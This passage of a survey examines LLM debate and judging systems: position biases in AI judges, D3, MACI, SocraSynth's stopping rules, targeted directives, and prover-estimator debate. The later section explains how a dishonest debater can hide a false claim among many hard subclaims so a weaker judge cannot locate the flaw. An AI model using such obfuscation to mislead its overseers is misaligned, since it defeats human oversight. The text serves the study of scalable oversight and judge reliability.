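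Liang and colleagues also tested 100 shorter debates from a website where users vote on the winner. They coded a win for one side as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the other side as 1, and measured the typical error on a scale where 100 means always picking the wrong side. When the judge scored each side and the higher score won, Debatrix had an error of 42, compared with 45 for GPT-4 and 50 for GPT-3.5 reading the whole debate. Calling every debate a tie would give 48. For the votes on argument quality alone, Debatrix's error was 47.5, slightly worse than the 47.2 from calling every debate a tie. Debatrix therefore helped somewhat in predicting the overall winner, but apparently not in judging who argued better, which a score used for steering needs to measure.

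Liang and colleagues estimate that Debatrix, which takes notes, processes about seven times as much text for a competition debate as a judge that reads the debate once. A system that already scores every exchange has done part of this extra processing. But if its judge misreads an early speech and keeps only its notes, it cannot correct the mistake later.

### The advantage of speaking first or last

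In the university debates, GPT-4 chose the team that spoke last in 56 of its 66 verdicts and the other team from the second half in the remaining ten. It never chose a team from the first half, although those teams won more often. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute everyone else without being refuted in turn. Debatrix spread its choices much more evenly.

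Human judges can have the opposite bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that people judging debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, barely better than guessing, so speaking order mattered far more than which side was right. Many of these debates included material designed to bias the judge, but the gap was wider in the 72 judgements without it, at 75% against 32%.

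How much order affects an AI judge depends on the model. In debates about Covid and climate claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o more than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of ordinary answers instead of debates. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

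Asking the judge the same question again does not expose this bias, because a judge that always prefers the first answer will be very consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), also a study of AI judges in general, compared 16 judges. Qwen 3 8B was among the most biased by position, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical.

A better check is to change the order and see whether the verdict changes. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) had pairs of models debate each of 25 topics twice, swapping sides and speaking order. GPT-4 judged each full transcript after four rounds, and a model won a topic only if it won both debates. Llama-2-70b won seven topics against the smaller Llama-2-13b and lost none, leaving 18 without a winner. Some of those may have had no winner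 because one side was easier to argue, but a single debate would have hidden the problem whatever its cause.

Three student volunteers also read 50 debates each between those two models and agreed with GPT-4 on the winner 81% of the time. That is decent agreement, but it doesn't show that the winner had the better evidence. The main reason GPT-4 gave for its choice was most often clarity or coherence.

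### How much depends on the judge

Moniri and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with Llama-3-70b as the judge. Most results stayed the same, but one reversed. Llama-2-13b had lost to Mixtral, another open model, by five topics to none when GPT-4 was the judge, but it won by eight to four with Llama-3-70b.

A judge has even more discretion when a question has no right answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, ending with concluding arguments, and a judge could pick a winner or declare a tie. The researchers tried every combination of five models as debaters and judges.

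The share of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model was debating, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges stick to their initial stance regardless of the debate. Their figures support only a narrower claim, because two judges with the same share of ties could still disagree about which debates were tied. Even so, a close final score on a question like the library's may reflect the judge more than the arguments.

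Changing judges partway through a project is risky. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, rescored fixed sets of answers with successive versions of two families of models. The only robust improvement came from moving up from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. Stronger judges were still biased by position and length, though less so. If one model gives the running score and another gives the final score, a change between them might therefore have nothing to do with the debate.

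Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that polling the same judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels of judges usually improve judgements, but that having the judges debate each other often makes the judgements worse. Neither result comes from scoring debates, but both support combining independent verdicts from unrelated models. Chang's three judges were related models, all from OpenAI.

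### When a second round makes the final score worse

A second round of debate mostly made the final scores less accurate in *MADRAG*, the essay-marking system mentioned earlier. Its Advocate and Skeptic debate one criterion at a time, such as organisation, and the judge also sees example essays with known marks.

The researchers tried one and two rounds of debate and varied which agent spoke first. They measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows their results averaged over the four criteria for the first set of essays and the six for the second.

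| What the judge read | First set, one round | First set, two rounds | Second set, one round | Second set, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate opened by the Advocate | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Debate opened by the Skeptic | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Both debates | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

When the judge read both debates, the second round reduced agreement on all ten criteria. When it read only the Advocate's, agreement fell on eight and rose slightly on two. The Skeptic's debates were nearly useless after either round. (The paper labels the single debates "advocate-only" and "skeptic-only", but the Advocate's one-round results closely match those of the full method, in which the Skeptic replies, so the labels probably refer to who speaks first.)

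The researchers suggest that longer debates become wordy, drift off the point and accumulate contradictions, but they did not test this explanation. They ran each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The drop from 0.54 to 0.23 is less likely to be noise, especially because the scores on every criterion moved in the same direction.

Their analysis of errors suggests another way a debate can mislead its judge. They examined cases in which two human markers roughly agreed and the full one-round system's mark was more than a point from their average. In about a third of these cases, the main cause was that the judge had adopted the debaters' framing of the essay. In another 18%, it was that the judge had accepted a false claim from the debate. Most of the wrong marks were too low, as one would expect if the judge gave too much weight to the objections of the Skeptic,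 who spoke last.

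## Turning a low score into a request for a deeper counterargument

In *MADRAG*, the second round of debate was just more debate. A directive uses the extra turn differently, by sending a debater to work on one point that the judge's scores have singled out. The basic loop is short:

1. Score each point the debaters have made so far, with a reason for each score.
2. Choose one point as the target.
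3. Choose the recipient, either the debater who made the point or its opponent.
4. Write the directive.
5. Collect the new turn and let the other side answer it.
6. Score the point again. Then pick another target or move on to the closing statements.

Step 1 needs a score for each point, such as CRIT's ratings of individual reasons or a verdict on each challenge, rather than one score for a whole turn or case.

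The reply in step 5 is easy to leave out, but without it the recipient's score may rise only because nobody has objected to its new turn yet. Each pass through the loop therefore takes at least three more model calls, for the new turn, the reply and the new score.

### Which point to pick

The simplest rule is to pick the lowest-scoring point. Chang uses it in CRIT, where one way to find rival reasons is to have the model attack the arguments it has just rated lowest. CRIT is the earliest example among the debate systems covered here, but the idea is older. In *Argument Undermining* (2021), Alshomary, Syed and colleagues built a program that ranks an argument's premises by weakness and then writes a counterargument against the weakest.

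The researchers trained their program on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Repliers often quote the sentence they are answering, and the researchers labeled the quoted sentences as weak. The program ranked a quoted sentence first in 50.6% of posts, compared with 42.5% for picking at random. Current models would probably do better, but the labels are doubtful because people may quote a sentence because it is central to the argument, or just because it is easy to answer.

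The researchers also tested whether a target sentence helps a model write a counterargument. They gave a small language model the sentence that a human replier had quoted, and people compared its counterargument with one from a similar model that had no target. A majority of raters found the targeted counterargument more relevant in 56% of cases and more appropriate in 56%. The benefit was modest, and the model did not have to find the weak sentence itself.

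The lowest-scoring point may also be the wrong one to work on. Suppose two judges rate debater A's points in the library debate, which B is winning:

| A's point | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Could settling it change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines keep poorer families away | 9 | 4 | No |
| Collecting fines costs more than they bring in | 3 | 3 | No |
| Books will still come back without fines | 5 | 5 | Yes |

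The lowest-score rule would pick the cost of collecting fines. B has already said the money is irrelevant, so a better argument about costs might change nothing. Picking the point the judges disagree on most would select the one about poorer families. Asking A for a new argument there could help if the current one is ambiguous, but the judges may just have different standards, which no new argument would fix.

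The third rule is to pick the point with the greatest effect on the verdict. To find it, the system can ask the judge to decide the debate twice for each point, once assuming A is right and once assuming A is wrong. This rule fits the purpose of the debate best, but it takes the most computation and relies on the judge to predict its own reaction to arguments it hasn't read.

The target also depends on the judge under any rule, since Chang's three judges disagreed about A's weakest topic. None of the systems discussed here compares the three rules, so the third is supported only by argument, without test results.

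### Repair or attack

Once the system has chosen a point to target, it can ask the point's author to repair it or the opponent to attack it. CRIT and *Argument Undermining* both take the second approach. Chang's phrase for SocraSynth, "more in-depth counterarguments on specific points", could mean either, because it could describe an agent repairing its own thin counterargument or attacking a thin argument for the other side's position.

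Attacking a point that already has a low score seems a poor use of a turn, because the judge has mostly discounted it. Attacking a high-scoring point is more informative, since it may show that the judge was too generous. It is usually better to repair a weak point, because this helps to show whether the idea is bad or the debater just argued it badly. CRIT still needs to attack weak points, because it reads a single text with no opponent and has to find the objections itself.

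However, if only the losing side gets directives, it gets unfair help, and the final score no longer compares two equal efforts. Giving each side one directive per exchange would reduce the problem. The final scores would then measure how well each side argues with help, which is fine for getting the best arguments but less useful for comparing the debaters.

### What to ask for

A debater that receives only a number, such as 5 out of 10, has to guess what went wrong. If the score comes with reasons, the debater can see, for example, that it never answered a point about waiting lists. An explicit instruction also specifies what the next turn should contain.

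More detail makes the repair easier, but it also lets the judge's ideas into the debater's case. If the directive suggests blocking the cards of borrowers with late books, the judge will later be scoring its own suggestion. A good directive therefore names the gap and leaves the debater to fill it:

> Your opponent argued that waiting lists will grow if the library drops its fines. You have not explained what would make people return books on time. Describe one specific way to do this and explain why it would work. Give evidence from a real library if you have any, and say so if you have none. Do not repeat your other points. Use at most 100 words.

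Compare this with a request for more text:

> Your argument about waiting lists scored 5 out of 10. Please develop it in more depth.

A debater could satisfy the second request by restating its argument at twice the length. The first is harder to satisfy with padding and easier to check, because the judge can see whether the reply contains a mechanism. The debater is allowed to admit that it lacks evidence because a model under pressure to produce a source may invent one. This will help only if the judge does not penalize the admission more than an unsupported claim.

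The debate on regulating language models shows that general requests can achieve little. After B objected that lower compliance fees for small institutions would be hard to run fairly, A replied in the third round that such problems were "challenges to be solved". In the fourth round, A said there were lessons to draw from other sectors where regulation had worked better, but named no sector. B had also appealed to the history of regulation in other sectors without giving an example. A directive for either side to name one sector and describe what happened there would have targeted this gap.

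In that debate, both agents went through all five topics in every round, with no scores or targeted requests between rounds. Chang proposed such requests, but none of his three reported experiments tests them, and his pseudo-code uses the score only to decide when to stop.

Later work on CRIT comes closer to giving debaters explicit instructions. In the original procedure, the model justifies its ratings after computing the score. At this step, *TRACE* (2026) also requires the evaluator to explain "what repair would strengthen the claim". A system could send that explanation to a debater almost unchanged.

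*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) describes a system that turns any uncertainty left at the end of a debate into a plan for what information to retrieve next. When a fact is missing, this seems better than asking a debater for a deeper counterargument. A model that doesn't know how many books a library lost after dropping its fines won't find out by arguing further, and it may produce a convincing number anyway.

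### A system with feedback in every round

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes the system closest to a working version of the loop. D3 decides which of two language-model answers to a question is better. Its debaters, called advocates, each defend one of the answers.

In D3's iterative protocol, each answer has one advocate, who writes a short defence of it. A judge marks each defence from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, depth and how well it deals with the opponent's points. The judge also writes feedback for each advocate, which the prompt limits to about 50 words. In the next round, the advocates revise their arguments using this feedback and the opponent's last argument.

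The debate stops when the difference between the two scores stabilizes, or when it reaches a token limit or the maximum of five rounds. A jury of five models then reads the whole transcript, including the judge's scores and feedback. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, and scores both answers. The majority decides. A tie can happen only if at least one juror scores the answers equally, and the judge's score breaks it.

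The one-round protocol has three advocates for each answer instead of one. They write their defences independently, the system merges each set of three into a single defence, and the jury decides. The advocates have no second turn, so they can't use feedback.

D3 sends each advocate scores for its argument, with reasons. The judge scores the defence as a whole, so D3 does not target a specific point. The judge can mention a particular weakness in its feedback, but D3 does not check whether the advocate addressed it.

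The table compares both protocols with a single judge that picks an answer without a debate, and with ChatEval, an earlier system in which several models with different personas discuss the answers. GPT-4-Turbo plays every role. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the system's choice matches the human preference. The last two columns are for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions.

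| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 | $0.09 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 | $0.28 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 | $0.31 |
| D3, iterative | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 | $0.47 |

The iterative protocol is the most accurate on all three benchmarks, but only by 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points over the one-round protocol. On MT-Bench, it uses 52% more tokens to gain 1.2 points. (The text of the paper gives the increase as 42%, and says that the iterative protocol costs 4.65 times as much as a single judge, whereas the token counts give 5.5 times.)

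Debates lasted 2.71 rounds on average, and 58% stopped by the second round. An advocate can't use the feedback from the last round, so it gets only one chance to revise in a two-round debate. On average, each advocate had 1.71 chances.

### What D3 shows about feedback

The 1.2-point difference is weak evidence of whether the feedback helped, because the iterative protocol also differs from the one-round protocol in the number of advocates, the number of rounds and whether an advocate sees its opponent's argument. The feedback could have added more than 1.2 points, with part of the benefit offset by having two fewer advocates per answer, or it could have had no effect, with the whole gain coming from letting advocates respond to their opponents.

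The difference is only slightly larger than the variation between sets of jurors. Accuracy on MT-Bench had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across ten random sets of juror personas.

Harrasse and colleagues also say that the iterative protocol improves on the one-round protocol in 28% of cases, and that the one-round protocol is right where the iterative one fails in only 4%. The 28% can't be the share of all comparisons in which the iterative protocol corrected a wrong verdict, because the one-round protocol was wrong in only 14.9%. Perhaps "improves" includes cases where the verdict was the same but the argument was better.

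The ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time, don't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rounds. They vary the number of jurors, the personas and the stopping rule, but never remove the feedback while keeping the rounds. The largest reported gain came from changing the jury. Going from one juror to five, all without personas, raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.3%, and adding personas raised it to 85.1%.

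Even that result is hard to interpret, because one juror without a persona got the same accuracy and chance-corrected agreement as the single judge with no debate. If that juror read a debate, the arguments by themselves improved neither score. If its result is the single-judge baseline under another name, the gain from one juror to five also includes any effect of the debate.

In the analysis of stopping, the researchers forced debates to continue after the scores had settled. Only 6% of verdicts changed, and most of those were ties, so further feedback rarely mattered once a debate had met the stopping rule. The first round of feedback may still have been useful, and the analysis didn't cover debates whose scores were still moving.

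Settled scores also call for caution because the judge's prompts include its previous scores, so it may keep the difference steady partly to be consistent with itself. One prompt also includes an instruction to aim for feedback that will "lead to more divergent scores in future rounds". A judge that follows this instruction will try to separate the two sides even if neither answer is much better than the other. The headings over the paper's prompts appear to be swapped, so it isn't clear which protocol used this one.

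A direct test would keep one advocate per answer and fix the number of rounds. One group of advocates would get the judge's real feedback, another would see only the opponent's argument, and a third would get feedback written for an unrelated debate. The jury would not see the judge's scores. If the real feedback led to more correct verdicts than either alternative, the content of the feedback would be the likely reason. The judge's own scores would not be enough to measure the benefit, since a judge may reward a debater for following its advice.

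### The convergence theorem

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it is much weaker than their claim that the chance of ranking the answers wrongly approaches zero as the debate goes on.

It treats the gap between the two answers' scores as an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. A round counts as a success if the gap is wider than it was in the round before. After r rounds with w successes, the gap follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, and its expected value is:

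(α₀ + w) / (α₀ + β₀ + r)

The numbers α₀ and β₀ describe the assumptions made before the debate. By the theorem, if the expected gap converges to the true gap, the gap itself will almost certainly be close to the true gap after enough rounds. The proof shows that the distribution narrows as r grows, which brings the gap near its expected value, but it assumes that the expected value approaches the true gap. Whether this assumption holds is the main question for a debate, because a judge that is consistently fooled can also become more and more certain.

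The model's expected gap also depends on how often the gap widens, when it should depend on how wide the gap is. With α₀ and β₀ set to 1, a gap that widens by a single point in each of four rounds gives an expected gap of 5/6, or 0.83. If the judge instead finds a steady gap of 60 points out of 120 in all four rounds, there are no successes and the expected gap is 1/6, or 0.17, even though the answers differ far more.

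Even if the model were right, the theorem would be of little use for understanding real D3 debates, because they are so short. After two successes in three rounds, the expected gap is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a lot of uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1.

According to a second theorem, about the one-round protocol, having several advocates per answer and keeping the best defence for each widens the expected score gap between the answers whenever the better answer's defences tend to score higher. This is false in general. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 100, while a defence of the worse answer is equally likely to score 60 or 90. With one advocate each, the average gap is 25. With three, the worse answer's best defence averages 86.25, so the gap shrinks to 13.75. Extra attempts help the side with more room to improve, which may be the side that is wrong.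 In practice, D3 also merges the three defences instead of keeping the best, so the theorem doesn't describe the protocol closely.

### Letting the opponent pick the point

In all the designs so far, some judge or program must identify which point is weak. But debate was originally meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters, and a judge who can reliably find the flaw in an argument has less need of an opponent to point it out.

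In the recursive form of debate that Irving and colleagues analysed in 2018, one debater splits its answer into smaller claims, and the opponent chooses which one to challenge. The first debater then splits that claim, and they repeat the process until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to check. If every claim splits into four and the debate goes five levels deep, the full argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one.

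*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author defends the function step by step, and the critic challenges one step, which uses an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge now has to check only which version the software uses.

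The opponent has a strong incentive to find a real flaw and may know much more than the judge. But it is trying to win, so it may choose a point that it can use to confuse the judge instead of one where it is right. It may also be unable to find the flaw. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

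Their example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't show which one without factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Scores from the judge would not help, because the judge has no reason to rate one range lower than another.

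### Betting on the weak point

Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes who chooses the claim to pursue. The prover splits its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses which claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

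Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in a round is:

direction × (outcome − probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover says the probability is too low, −1 if it says too high, and 0 if it says about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Only the last round uses human judgement to decide the outcome. In earlier rounds, the protocol calculates the outcome from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of claims, so the prover gains by catching the estimator contradicting itself.

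Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages to zero. So the prover no longer gains, on average, by hiding the flaw, even though the estimator never finds it.

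Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with computing effort comparable to the prover's. But the effort grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per step, so the number of claims must stay small.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50%. An estimator could use such small doubts to defeat an honest prover. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the separate claims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. The claim that most studies of a drug found it effective is fairly stable if two-thirds of them did, because up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need this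 condition.

These results are mathematical, and it is uncertain how closely language models trained on these rewards would follow the strategies in the proofs. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability and fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

A system that scores every point could still use part of the idea by letting debaters appeal. After each exchange, a debater would choose one of the judge's scores, say whether it was too high or too low, and argue about that point next. In the library debate, A might appeal against its 5 for the claim that books will still come back, and B against A's 9 for the claim about poorer families. The appeals would help the judge find its mistakes. The system would need to penalise failed appeals to stop debaters from appealing against everything, but for a question like the library's, it would have no known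 answer to show which appeals had failed.

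## Using scores to admit arguments, silence agents and stop the debate

Besides issuing directives, which add turns to a debate, a system can use scores to reject an argument, silence an agent for a round or end the debate. These actions are simpler than writing a directive because the program only has to compare numbers. But mistakes are harder to correct, because agents can't defend an argument that never entered the debate.

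### SocraSynth's stopping rule

Chang's loop depends on two numbers, the CRIT score and a contentiousness setting that controls how combative the agents are. In a test on gene editing, GPT-4 with contentiousness set to 0.9 raised strong objections and used phrases like "unacceptable risks". At 0.5 it gave equal weight to the pros and cons, and at 0 it was completely supportive.

The agents write their opening arguments with the setting at 0.9. Before each exchange, SocraSynth divides the setting by 1.2 and continues only if the result is above 0.1. The setting is 0.101 after 12 divisions and 0.084 after 13, so a debate can have at most 12 exchanges between the openings and the closing statements. It falls to 0.43 by the fourth exchange, so nine of the 12 exchanges in a full-length debate would take place below 0.5, the level at which GPT-4 stopped taking a side.

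The loop also ends if the CRIT score is lower than it was after the previous exchange. This is almost the opposite of Chang's description, which is that the debate stops when argument quality "plateaus". If the judge gives every exchange a 7, quality has plateaued, but the debate runs for all 12 exchanges. It usually ends within three exchanges if the scores vary at random around 7.

To see why, suppose that quality never changes and that each score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that ties don't occur. The loop survives n scored exchanges only if the n scores happen to come out in increasing order. There are n! possible orders, all equally likely, so the chance of this is 1/n!. The average number of exchanges up to and including the first fall is the sum of these chances, starting from n = 0:

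1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e ≈ 2.72

The limit of 12 exchanges makes no practical difference to this average. Half of these debates end after the second exchange, five in six end by the third, and only one in 24 reaches a fifth.

A judge's scores can fall even when the arguments are improving. Suppose the arguments get better by half a point per exchange, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. In 36% of cases, the second exchange will score lower than the first. Averaging four scores per exchange would reduce this to 24%, provided the errors are independent.

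Even a genuine fall in scores is ambiguous. The arguments may be getting worse, but the agents are also becoming milder, and the judge may score combative arguments higher.

### How MACI admits and weighs arguments

Chang and Chang's system, Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence (MACI), is meant to lower contentiousness only when a debate stalls. It also filters the arguments. In its main test, two models diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. In every round, each model gives its probabilities for the possible diseases, its arguments and the evidence passages it relies on. The moderator, a program that runs the debate, then takes five steps.

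**1. Admit or reject each argument.** The moderator calculates an evidence score q by turning the cited passages into vectors and measuring how closely their average points in the same direction as a target vector. Judges from a different model family also give the argument a CRIT score from 0 to 1, which in MACI is a plain average of ratings for evidence, logic and relevance. Argument i enters the record only if it passes both thresholds:

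qᵢ ≥ τ_Q and CRITᵢ ≥ τ_CRIT

The thresholds start at 0.5 for evidence and 0.3 for CRIT.

**2. Update the agents' weights.** Each agent u has a reliability Γ, which starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards its average CRIT score in each round:

Γᵤ(new) = 0.8 × Γᵤ(old) + 0.2 × average CRITᵤ

An agent's weight ω is its share of the total reliability. (A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero.) The moderator uses the weights to combine the two sets of probabilities into one, p = ω_A p_A + ω_B p_B.

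**3. Measure agreement and certainty.** Disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' probabilities:

D = ½ KL(p_A ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_B ‖ m), where m = ½(p_A + p_B)

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all the diseases, and it grows as p moves away from m. D is 0 if the agents give identical probabilities and 1 if they have no disease in common. The moderator also computes the information gain, which is the fall in the uncertainty of the combined probabilities since the last round:

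I = max(0, H(old p) − H(new p)) / log N

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and N is the number of possible answers.

**4. Adjust the settings.** The moderator divides recent progress by the amount still left to make. For disagreement, this means dividing the average fall in D over the last three rounds by its average level before each fall. If the ratio is below a small threshold, the moderator sets a flag π_D to 1. It sets a second flag, π_I, in the same way for information gain. The contentiousness C then changes by this rule:

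C(new) = max(0, C(old) − 0.2 π_I − 0.2 π_D)

The starting value is 0.7 when the initial evidence is good and the agents mostly agree, 0.9 when the evidence is poor and they disagree, and 0.8 otherwise. When information gain stalls, the moderator also raises both admission thresholds.

**5. Decide whether to stop.** The debate ends when both flags have been on for two rounds in a row, the evidence score is above its threshold, and both agents have cited at least 30% of the passages cited by either.

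The weights change slowly. If A's arguments average 0.9 in every round and B's average 0.5, A's weight is 0.54 after one round and only 0.58 after three. The weights matter most when the agents favour different diseases by similar margins, because a small difference in weight can then decide the answer.

The evidence score measures only whether a passage is on topic, so a false passage about dengue fever can score as high as a true one if it resembles the target as closely.

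### What MACI's results support

Chang and Chang tested the system on 1,500 cases. The models could name any disease, and the table shows how often their first choice was right. Self-consistency means sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per case | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 6,800 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of 20 | 73.9% | 92,300 | 1.0 |
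| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 74.7% | 128,600 | 1.0 |
| Debate with fixed contentiousness | 74.1% | 22,600 | 3.3 |
| MACI | 77.8% | 18,400 | 2.7 |

MACI beat every alternative by at least 3.1 points. Removing the evidence threshold lowered its accuracy to 72.6%, and giving the agents equal weights lowered it to 74.8%. Accuracy was 73.9% with contentiousness held high throughout and 71.8% with it held low.

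None of the ablations removed the CRIT threshold or the stopping rule, so their contribution is unknown. The CRIT threshold may have had very little effect, because in the two cases that Chang and Chang describe in detail, the average CRIT score was between 0.75 and 0.92, far above the starting threshold of 0.3. They also report that CRIT scores rose during debates as the moderator filtered out weak arguments, but filtering can raise the average even if the agents' arguments don't improve.

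It isn't clear that the stopping rule worked as described, either. In one case, GPT-4o initially put dengue fever at 60%, while Gemini put an unspecified viral infection at 60%. Disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 to 0.02, and the debate ended after the third round with both agents favouring dengue, the correct answer. But by the formula in step 4, the progress ratio was then about 0.58, far from a stall. Contentiousness also fell by 0.2 after every round, as it would on a fixed schedule. Two appendices give other versions of the stopping rule, one using CRIT scores instead of disagreement.

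In a second experiment, two agents rated the political bias of 619 news articles from −2 to +2. MACI's ratings were on average 0.12 from the centre, compared with 0.38 for debates without a contentiousness schedule. Chang and Chang treat this as a reduction in bias. But a system that rated every article 0 would score perfectly on this measure, so the measure can't show whether MACI judged the articles correctly.

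They also prove that, if the agents keep moving towards a weighted average of their views, disagreement never grows and the debate eventually stops. This helps control costs, but the agents could still converge on a wrong answer.

### Silencing the lowest-ranked agent

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested a harsher use of scores. Three small or medium-sized open models discussed how events such as a wildfire that halted oil production would affect US inflation, and each gave a numerical forecast. Each debate had two rounds, and the study ran every protocol five times on each of 20 events.

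In all the protocols, an agent wrote two drafts of each turn and a judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, kept the one it scored higher. This is best-of-N with N = 2. The protocols differed in what happened around this step:

- With no interaction, the agents never saw each other's messages.
- In the within-round protocol, an agent saw what others had already said in the current round.
- In the cross-round protocol, an agent saw only the previous round.
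- The rank-adaptive protocol was the same as cross-round, except that the judge's scores also ranked the agents. Higher-ranked agents were more likely to speak early in the next round, and the lowest-ranked agent had to stay silent.

The agreement score is 1 minus the ratio of the final forecasts' variance to the first forecasts' variance, with negative results counted as 0. The last column shows the share of turns in which an agent named another agent and used a word such as "agree" or "challenge".

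| Protocol | Agreement score | Turns responding to another agent |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.325 | none possible |
| Cross-round | 0.359 | 28% |
| Within-round | 0.434 | 32% |
| Rank-adaptive | 0.647 | 26% |

The rank-adaptive protocol produced significantly more agreement than any other protocol, and Zargari Marandi recommends it when consensus is the priority. But silencing an agent can raise the agreement score without changing anyone's mind. Suppose three agents first forecast 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the third is silenced and the other two repeat their forecasts, the variance falls from 0.19 to 0.005 and the agreement score is 0.97.

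The way the score treats negative results also inflates it. Three agents drawing their forecasts at random from the same normal distribution in both rounds would score about 0.31 on average, close to the result with no interaction. If only two of them gave a forecast in the second round, the average would be about 0.42. Silencing an agent therefore raises the score even when forecasts are random, which explains some of the protocol's advantage. The study didn't test silencing an agent at random, which would have shown how much the judge's ranking added.

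The study also didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate. It tested the judge on only five pairs of comments, and in each pair the judge had to prefer the relevant comment to the irrelevant one. One of the irrelevant comments was about hiking and nice weather. Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge can tell which of three economic arguments to cut.

Every protocol used the two-draft step, so the results can't show what that step does by itself. Picking the better draft is a milder intervention than silencing an agent, since the agent still gets its turn.

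### A sequential test for agreement

SocraSynth's and D3's stopping rules both track the quality of the arguments. D3's rule ends the debate when the gap between the judge's scores settles. MACI's main rule tracks whether the agents agree. Agreement can be informative when each agent defends its own answer, but it makes much less sense as a reason to stop the library debate, where A and B are assigned opposing sides.

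Where agreement does matter, a system needs to decide how much evidence of it is enough. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses the sequential probability ratio test, a classic statistical method by Abraham Wald. After each round, a judge scores from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions match. The test compares how likely that score would be if the agents had converged, f₁(s), with how likely it would be if they hadn't, f₀(s). It adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

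Λ = log[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + log[f₁(s₂)/f₀(s₂)] + …

The debate stops with a finding of consensus if Λ reaches an upper threshold, log((1 − β)/α), and with a finding of no consensus if it reaches a lower one, log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the chance of wrongly finding consensus, and β is the chance of wrongly finding none. If both are 5%, the thresholds are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. At the upper threshold, the scores are 19 times as likely under consensus as without it. If Λ has reached neither threshold after eight rounds, the debate stops anyway.

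In Morandi's worked example, scores average 0.67 when there is consensus and 0.37 when there isn't. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the running total, which is enough to stop the debate immediately. A first score of 0.6 adds only 0.90, so the debate continues. If the next score is 0.7, it adds 2.14, which brings the total to 3.04 and ends the debate.

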